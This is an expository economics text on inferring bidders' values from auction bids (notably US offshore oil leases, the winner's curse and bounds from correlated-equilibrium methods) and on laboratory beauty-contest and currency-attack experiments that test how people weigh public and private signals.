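Suppose four oil firms each have an independent estimate of a tract, uniform between 0 and 1, and the tract is worth the average of the four estimates. If only two firms bid, for reasons unrelated to their estimates, a bidder with estimate s who ties with the rival expects the tract to be worth (2s + 1)/4. If all four bid and this bidder ties with one rival for the highest bid, the other two estimates must be below s and average s/2, so the expected value is 3s/4. The average value an observer recovers from the bids therefore falls from 0.5 with two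 bidders to 0.375 with four. If each firm instead had a private value for the tract, this average would not depend on the number of bidders.

### Offshore oil leases

This comparison fails if the number of bidders depends on something the firms know and the observer does not. In the last example, suppose tracts with four bidders are a third more valuable than those with two, and all the firms know it. The average recovered value is then 0.375 × 4/3, or 0.5, the same as with two bidders. The higher value of these tracts exactly offsets the effect of the winner's curse, so the observer wrongly concludes that values are private.

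*Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry* (Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna, 2020) addresses this problem for US offshore oil and gas leases. In its model, the firms' private signals can be correlated, and a tract can have features that all the firms know but the data omit. These features can also affect how many firms bid.

To separate the winner's curse from the hidden quality of the tracts, an observer needs a variable that changes the number of bidders without changing what a tract is worth. The observer also assumes that better hidden features never reduce the number of bidders. If two tracts look alike in the data and have the same value of this variable, the one with more bidders probably has better hidden features. Because the variable differs across other tracts, the observer can then compare tracts of similar hidden quality that attracted different numbers of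 bidders.

They find evidence of common values, correlated private signals and hidden shared features. They also find that ignoring the hidden features obscures the evidence of common values, as in the example.

The weak point of this approach is the outside variable. Many things that draw firms to a tract, such as a discovery on a neighboring tract, also raise its expected value, and a variable that did both would bring back the original problem.

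Gimenes and Guerre (2019), in *Nonparametric identification of an interdependent value model with buyer covariates*, use characteristics of the bidders instead. They prove that first-price bids can identify a model with both private and common elements if recorded characteristics shift each bidder's signal. This does not contradict Laffont and Vuong, because the characteristics provide information beyond the bids.

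Firms' behavior after the auction is also informative. *Information Design in Common Value Auction with Moral Hazard* (Nguyen, 2021) studies offshore auctions where the government reveals all the bids afterwards and the winner then decides whether to explore. Winners explored more often when the losing bids were higher, which suggests that they were learning from their rivals' estimates. With private values, they would have had nothing to learn. By itself, though, the correlation could also mean that all the firms already knew which tracts were promising. Losers would then have bid more for those tracts, and winners would have been more likely to explore them, even without looking at the other bids.

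### How low can revenue go?

An observer who cannot determine what bidders knew can still ask how much their information matters. Bergemann and colleagues calculate the lowest winning bids that any signals could produce when the distribution of values is known. Their main example has two bidders and a common value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the bidders know | Average revenue | Average total profit of the bidders |
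|---|---|---|
| Both know the value, or neither knows anything | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only one bidder knows the value | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Each has a private signal, and the value is the higher of the two | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If all information is public, the bidders have the same estimate of the item's value and compete until the price reaches it, so the seller receives the full estimated value. Bidders profit only from private information. The last row uses the same signals as the example illustrating Laffont and Vuong's result, and Bergemann and colleagues prove that revenue cannot fall below 1/6 under any other signals.

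The proof considers a bidder who raises every bid below some level to that level. In the last row, the winning bid is v/3 and each bidder earns 1/6 on average. A bidder who always bid 1/3 would win every auction and pay 1/3 for an object worth 1/2 on average, again earning 1/6, so the bidders are just willing to bid as little as they do. If the winning bid were only v/4, each bidder would earn 3/16 but could earn 1/4 by always bidding 1/4, so bids that low could not be an equilibrium under any signals.

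An observer can use average revenue to bound the average value. If the common value is uniformly distributed between 0 and some unknown maximum, average revenue is between a sixth and a half of that maximum. The average value is half the maximum, so it is between one and three times the average revenue.

### Bounding values when the signals are unknown

Tamer and colleagues use the whole distribution of bids without assuming that values are uniform. They assume only that the bids come from a Bayes correlated equilibrium, which allows for any signals beyond a specified minimum. For common values, that minimum is no information.

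Let φ(b) be the observed frequency of each combination of bids b, and x(v | b) the unknown probability that the object is worth v when those are the bids. Bidder i's profit, uᵢ, is v − bᵢ after winning and zero after losing. For every bidder i, every bid bᵢ and every alternative bid bᵢ′, obedience requires that

Σ φ(b) · x(v | b) · [uᵢ(b, v) − uᵢ(bᵢ′, b₋ᵢ, v)] ≥ 0

where the sum is over all values v and all combinations in which bidder i bids bᵢ. The distribution of values, π, must then satisfy

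π(v) = Σ φ(b) · x(v | b)

where the sum is over all combinations of bids. In the entry games, the observer had to try many candidate payoffs one at a time. Here the auction's rules fix the payoffs and only π and x are unknown. Both conditions are linear in them, so one linear program gives the lowest possible average value and another gives the highest.

Suppose two bidders each always bid 5. The object's average value must be at least 5, or they would lose money. If it were higher, at least one bidder would be earning no more than half the surplus and could get nearly all of it by bidding slightly above 5 and winning every time. So the average value is exactly 5. But the observer learns nothing about how much the value varies, because bidders with no information would bid 5 whether the object was always worth 5 or was equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. In simulations by Tamer and colleagues,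 the method also recovered the mean of the common value accurately but left a wide range for its standard deviation.

The bound from Bergemann and colleagues is much looser in this case, allowing an average value as high as 8.75 if the value cannot exceed 20. Their calculation rules out value distributions whose lowest possible winning bids are above the observed ones. Some of the remaining distributions could produce winning bids of 5 or less, but no signals would make them produce a winning bid of 5 every time.

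The method also helps when bidders share knowledge that the observer lacks. With common values, a feature of the object that the bidders see and the observer doesn't is a public signal about v, and the method already allows for any such signal. The observer can therefore pool different auctions without the kind of error that arose with the paintings.

### What the method can identify with private values

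For private values, Tamer and colleagues assume that each bidder knows at least their own value. Obedience must then hold for every combination of a bidder's value and bid. The observer can bound each bidder's distribution of values, but cannot tell from the bids whether bidders' values are correlated, because correlated signals could explain the same pattern. If values are independent, the observer can also test whether all bidders draw them from the same distribution, by checking whether any single distribution satisfies the conditions.

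Tamer and colleagues also state that if values are independent and bids are continuous, the formula of Li, Perrigne and Vuong recovers each bidder's distribution exactly, whatever extra signals the bidders have. This claim seems too strong. Their derivation treats a bidder's beliefs about rivals as depending only on the bid, but bidders also know their own values, and two bidders with different values may make the same bid. For instance, a bidder who values the object at 90 and has learned that the rival is weak might bid 40, and so might one who values it at 60 and has learned that the rival is strong. The formula would assign both the same value, somewhere between 60 and 90. It recovers the true distribution only if each bid comes from a single value.

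### The oil leases again

Tamer and colleagues apply the common-value version to offshore leases in Louisiana and Texas. Of the 3,036 auctions in the data, they use the 584 with exactly two bidders, leaving out a few with bids above $20,000 an acre. The average bid was $991 an acre, with a standard deviation of $1,825. They assume that the value per acre is at most $40,000 and follows a normal distribution cut off at both ends.

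The 95% confidence set includes means from 0 to about $4,000 an acre and standard deviations from near 0 to about $6,000, both for the normal distribution before the cut-off is applied. The true average value cannot be 0, because firms would then lose money on every lease they paid for.

Tamer and colleagues consider this range fairly small, and it is small compared with the maximum of $40,000, but it is wide compared with the average bid of $991. An official would learn little from it about how much of the leases' value the government was capturing.

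The method analyses auctions with two bidders separately, which assumes that each firm knew it had exactly one rival. A firm submitting a sealed bid may not have known this, and may have bid more in case there were other bidders.

The method can also bound revenue under different auction rules without first recovering the values, even if the bidders' information changes along with the rules.

All of these methods assume that bidders respond optimally to what they know. Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon, in *Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts*, test this assumption on leases in New Mexico, where they can estimate what the tracts turned out to be worth. Their tests do not depend on what signals the firms had. They find that firms bid systematically too little given the later outcomes, and that their decisions to take part in auctions were correlated. Possible explanations include collusion and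 excessive caution. Either would lead an observer who assumed equilibrium to mistake low bids for evidence of low values.

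## Do people weigh public and private signals as the theory says?

Martin and colleagues could only estimate what the New Mexico leases were worth. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every signal. We can then infer payoffs from the subjects' actions by assuming equilibrium, as an outside observer would, and compare them with the true payoffs.

### Matching a number and a partner

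In *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) ran a two-player version of Morris and Shin's beauty contest with 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer paired the subjects at random and drew a number θ between 50 and 450 for each pair. Each subject saw a private signal and a common signal that their partner also saw. Every signal was equally likely to be any value within 10 of θ, so the best estimate of θ was almost always the midpoint of the two signals.

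Each subject then chose a number. In one treatment, a subject who chose a when the partner chose a′ earned

200 − (a − a′)² − (a − θ)²

points. Matching the partner and matching the state mattered equally, so r was 0.5. Other treatments changed the weights on the two terms to give r = 0, 0.25 or 1, and *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* includes later sessions with r = 0.75. After each round, subjects learned θ, their partner's choice and their own payoff.

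Suppose that both players put a weight of γ on their private signal and the rest on the public one. A player's best guess of the partner's private signal is the midpoint of the player's own two signals. In equilibrium, therefore,

γ = (1 − r)/2 + rγ/2, which gives γ = (1 − r)/(2 − r)

The formula is the same for a large population with equally precise signals and a flat prior, because a player predicts one partner's private signal just as they would predict the average of many. An observer who sees γ and assumes equilibrium can solve for r:

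r = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)

With r = 0.5, the equilibrium weight on the private signal is one third. If subjects give it a weight of 0.4 instead, the observer infers that r = 0.2/0.6, or one third.

One possible reason for such a departure is that people reason only a few steps about one another. A one-step player ignores the partner and chooses the best estimate of θ, which puts a weight of 1/2 on each signal. A two-step player responds optimally to a one-step partner, which puts a weight of (2 − r)/4 on the private signal. The table compares these predictions with the average weights in the second half of each treatment. It also lists the values of r that an observer would infer from those averages.

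| True r | Private weight in equilibrium | Private weight of two-step players | Private weight of subjects | Inferred r, assuming equilibrium | Inferred r, assuming two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.03 |

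Subjects gave the public signal more weight as r rose, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts. An observer who assumed equilibrium would rank the five games correctly by r but underestimate r in every game where it was positive. When the true value was 0.5, the estimate would be below 0.25. Thirty rounds of practice did not bring the weights closer to equilibrium in the games with r = 0.25 and r = 0.5.

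When the signals are equally precise, limited reasoning always makes the observer's estimate of r too low, because each further step of reasoning moves more weight to the public signal. If everyone reasoned exactly two steps, the observer would estimate r as 2r/(2 + r), which is 0.4 when r is 0.5 and never more than two thirds. One-step players would always seem to have r = 0, however much they gained from matching their partners.

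The last column shows that assuming two steps of reasoning instead of equilibrium would help a lot when r is high and hardly at all when r is low. No single depth of reasoning fits every game. Cornand and Heinemann found that subjects in the games with r = 0.25 and r = 0.5 mostly put even more weight on the private signal than two-step players would.

Subjects also differed widely from one another. In the first set of sessions with r = 0.5, about 26% weighted the two signals almost equally, 3% were close to equilibrium, and 18% put clearly more weight on the private signal than the public one, which no number of steps can explain. An observer with data from only one of the 18 groups that played this game would infer a value of r between −0.17 and 0.49, depending on the group, and for two groups would conclude that the players wanted to act differently from each other.

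When r = 1, payoffs depend only on matching the partner, not on either signal. Following the public signal is an obvious way to coordinate, and using the private one can only make matching harder. Subjects still gave the private signal about a quarter of the weight, from which an observer would wrongly infer that they cared about θ. In the sessions where this game came early, they earned an average of 77 points out of a possible 100, compared with 92 for other groups who saw only the public signal.

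### Limited reasoning or mistaken beliefs?

Subjects could also depart from equilibrium because they misjudge the signals. If both players thought the public signal was only 64% as precise as the private one, the equilibrium private weight with r = 0.5 would be 0.44, which matches the observed average. The treatment with r = 0 rules this out, because subjects who cared only about θ gave the signals equal weight. An observer outside the laboratory rarely has such a treatment.

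A subtler mistake is to underestimate how much the public signal reveals about the partner. Cornand and Heinemann asked subjects to estimate both θ and their partner's estimate of θ. The correct weights on the private signal are 1/2 for the first estimate and 1/4 for the second, since half of the partner's estimate rests on the partner's own private signal, which the subject can only guess. In sessions where these questions came before any coordination game, the average weights were 0.51 and 0.43. Subjects weighted the signals almost correctly when estimating the state, but gave their own private signal far too much weight when estimating their partner's estimate.

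Cornand and Heinemann then calculated how people who made this mistake would play with unlimited steps of reasoning. In those sessions, with r = 0.5, they would put an average weight of 0.41 on the private signal, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium and 0.46 in the data. The mistake explains more than half of the gap. Two-step players who made the same mistake would choose 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.43, or 0.46, which matches the data.

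The other sessions fit this explanation less well. Subjects there answered the questions after playing the game with r = 0.5 for 30 rounds, and they put almost exactly the correct weight, 0.25, on the private signal when estimating their partner's estimate. Yet in the game they had just played, they gave the private signal a weight of 0.44. The published version, *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013), attributes the departure from equilibrium to subjects underestimating what public signals reveal about others' beliefs. That claim seems too strong for these sessions, where something else must have kept the private weight high.

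### When the signals differ in precision

Cornand and Heinemann's signals were equally precise. *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) varied the precision of the public signal, and the observer's errors became much worse. Its 108 subjects in Lyon played in groups of six, each trying to match both θ and the average choice of the other five. The private signal was always within 10 of θ, while the public one was within 5, 10 or 20. In every round, subjects stated their best estimate of θ before choosing an action.

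Let f be the weight that a player's estimate of θ puts on the public signal, and w the weight that the player's action puts on it. In equilibrium w = f + rw(1 − f), so

r = (w − f)/(w(1 − f))

The observer can calculate f from the signals' true precisions or take it from the estimates subjects stated. The table gives both results, using average weights.

| True r | Public signal within | Public weight in equilibrium | Public weight of subjects | Inferred r, from true precisions | Inferred r, from stated estimates |
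|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.86 | Negative | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Negative | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Subjects responded too little to differences in precision, so an observer who knew the true precisions would mistake complements for substitutes whenever the public signal was more precise. When the public signal was within 5 of θ, a correct estimate of θ would have given it 91% of the weight, but the subjects' estimates gave it 72%. Their actions gave it more than 72% because they wanted to match one another, but still less than 91%, so the observer would conclude that they wanted to differ from one another.

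When the public signal was less accurate than the private one, subjects gave it too much weight, and the observer would attribute this to a strong wish to coordinate. According to Baeriswyl and Cornand, Dale and Morgan had found in a 2012 experiment that people rely too heavily on an inaccurate public signal. Dale and Morgan did not ask subjects to estimate the state, so they could not tell how much of the excess reliance came from misjudging the signal and how much from trying to match others.

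With the stated estimates, the inferred r has the right sign in every case and is never far above its true value. Bergemann and Morris's result that an observer can recover r from known precisions therefore holds only if players also know those precisions and use them correctly. If they don't, the observer is better off asking players what they believe about the state than measuring how precise their signals are.

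With equally precise signals and r = 0.5, subjects in Lyon played almost exactly the equilibrium, while subjects in Strasbourg did not. Several differences in design might explain this. Subjects in Lyon had to choose a number between their two signals. They also stated an estimate of θ first, which may have made them think about the others' choices separately.

A third experiment suggests that equilibrium predicts choices better when less depends on long chains of reasoning. *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2011) used groups of seven, with r = 0.85 and equally precise signals. When all seven players saw the public signal, they gave it an average weight of 0.68, compared with 0.87 in equilibrium, and an observer would infer that r was 0.54. When only five saw it, the average weight across the whole group was 0.48, close to the equilibrium value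 of 0.50, and an observer would infer an r of about 0.8. Players who reason only two steps would produce average weights of 0.71 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, so limited reasoning makes much less difference when some players do not see the signal.

### Does public information make outcomes harder to predict?

In the currency game, precise public information allows several equilibria, which suggests that such information could make crises unpredictable. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this in 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 participants.

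Subjects chose between a safe action that paid T, either 20 or 50, and a risky one that paid Y if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people the risky action needed. In most sessions, five of the 15 subjects had to choose it when Y was 60. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw only a private signal within 10 of it. Subjects made ten choices in each of eight rounds, then did the same with the other value of T.

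Nearly everyone took the risk whenever the number they saw was above some threshold. The table shows the average thresholds for sessions that had the requirement just described and no experienced subjects.

| Safe payoff T | What subjects saw | Equilibrium threshold | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Y itself | Anything from 20 to 76 | 37.8 |
| 20 | Private signals | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | Y itself | Anything from 50 to 76 | 52.6 |
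| 50 | Private signals | 66.0 | 57.0 |

Suppose an observer knows everything about the game except the safe payoff, T, and takes the average threshold to be the equilibrium one. With private signals, the observer would estimate T almost exactly when it is 20, but would put it at only about 37 when it is 50, because subjects took the risky action more readily than in equilibrium, which makes the safe action look less attractive than it was. With public information, the observer could conclude only that T was no higher than the threshold. This bound is correct in both cases, but is much closer to the true value when T is 50.

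Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, conclude that outcomes were about as predictable with public information as with private signals. When everyone saw Y, a single value separated the successful attempts from the failures in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 with private signals. The range of Y in which the outcome was unclear averaged 2.6 points with public information and 3.7 with private signals, a difference of borderline significance at the 10% level. The thresholds varied about as much between sessions under both conditions. Public information more clearly lowered the threshold for success, by about 2.5 points, which raised the probability of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points.

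This is good evidence against the idea that several equilibria must lead to chaotic behaviour, but the subjects had advantages that currency traders lack. The same 15 people faced the same payoffs 80 times and saw the result after every round. Earlier games also affected their thresholds, which were about 5 points lower at T = 20 in groups that had already played with T = 50 than in groups that started at T = 20. An observer who did not know about the earlier games could mistake this gap for a difference in payoffs.

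Heinemann and colleagues could explain most of the thresholds under public information by assuming that each subject expected every other subject to take the risk with probability two thirds. They chose that figure after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new data. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games whose players have different payoffs and also found evidence that players hold simple beliefs about others. The equilibrium selected by global-games theory predicted individual choices less well than the assumption that each player considers every possible fraction of others taking an action equally likely and responds optimally to that belief.

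### Assuming less than equilibrium

If people do not play equilibrium strategies, an observer can make weaker assumptions and accept a range of answers. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer assume only that players respond optimally to some belief about the others, and that these beliefs account for the others' rationality up to a given number of steps. Unlike the two-step players above, these players need not start from any particular guess about how others behave. The range shrinks as the observer assumes more steps.

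For example, suppose that in the entry game with private shocks, each firm's shock is uniform between −1 and 1, β is known to be 0, and each firm enters 40% of markets. Suppose also that Δ, the profit a firm loses when its rival enters, is at most 1.

- **One step.** A firm with a shock above Δ enters whatever it believes, and a firm with a negative shock stays out. The entry rate must therefore be between (1 − Δ)/2 and 1/2, so Δ is at least 0.2.
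- **Two steps.** Each firm also knows that its rival's entry rate is in that range. A firm with a shock above Δ/2 is then sure to enter, so the entry rate is at least (1 − Δ/2)/2 and Δ is at least 0.4.
- **Three steps.** Repeating the argument with the new limits on the rival's entry rate puts Δ between 0.46 and 0.55.

The equilibrium assumption gives exactly 0.5. Assuming that firms reason three steps is nearly as informative in this game, but an observer who assumes only one or two steps cannot put any useful upper limit on Δ.

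The same approach can fail if players also misuse their signals. In Cornand and Heinemann's game, suppose the observer assumes only that subjects respond optimally to a partner who puts a weight g, somewhere between 0 and 1/2, on the private signal. Then r = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − g), where γ is the subject's own weight on the private signal. The average γ of 0.44 implies that r is between 0.12 and 0.24, but its true value is 0.5. For a γ of 0.44 to be optimal when r is 0.5, a subject would have to expect the partner to put a weight of 0.76 on the private signal, though even a partner who ignored everyone else should put only 0.5 on it.
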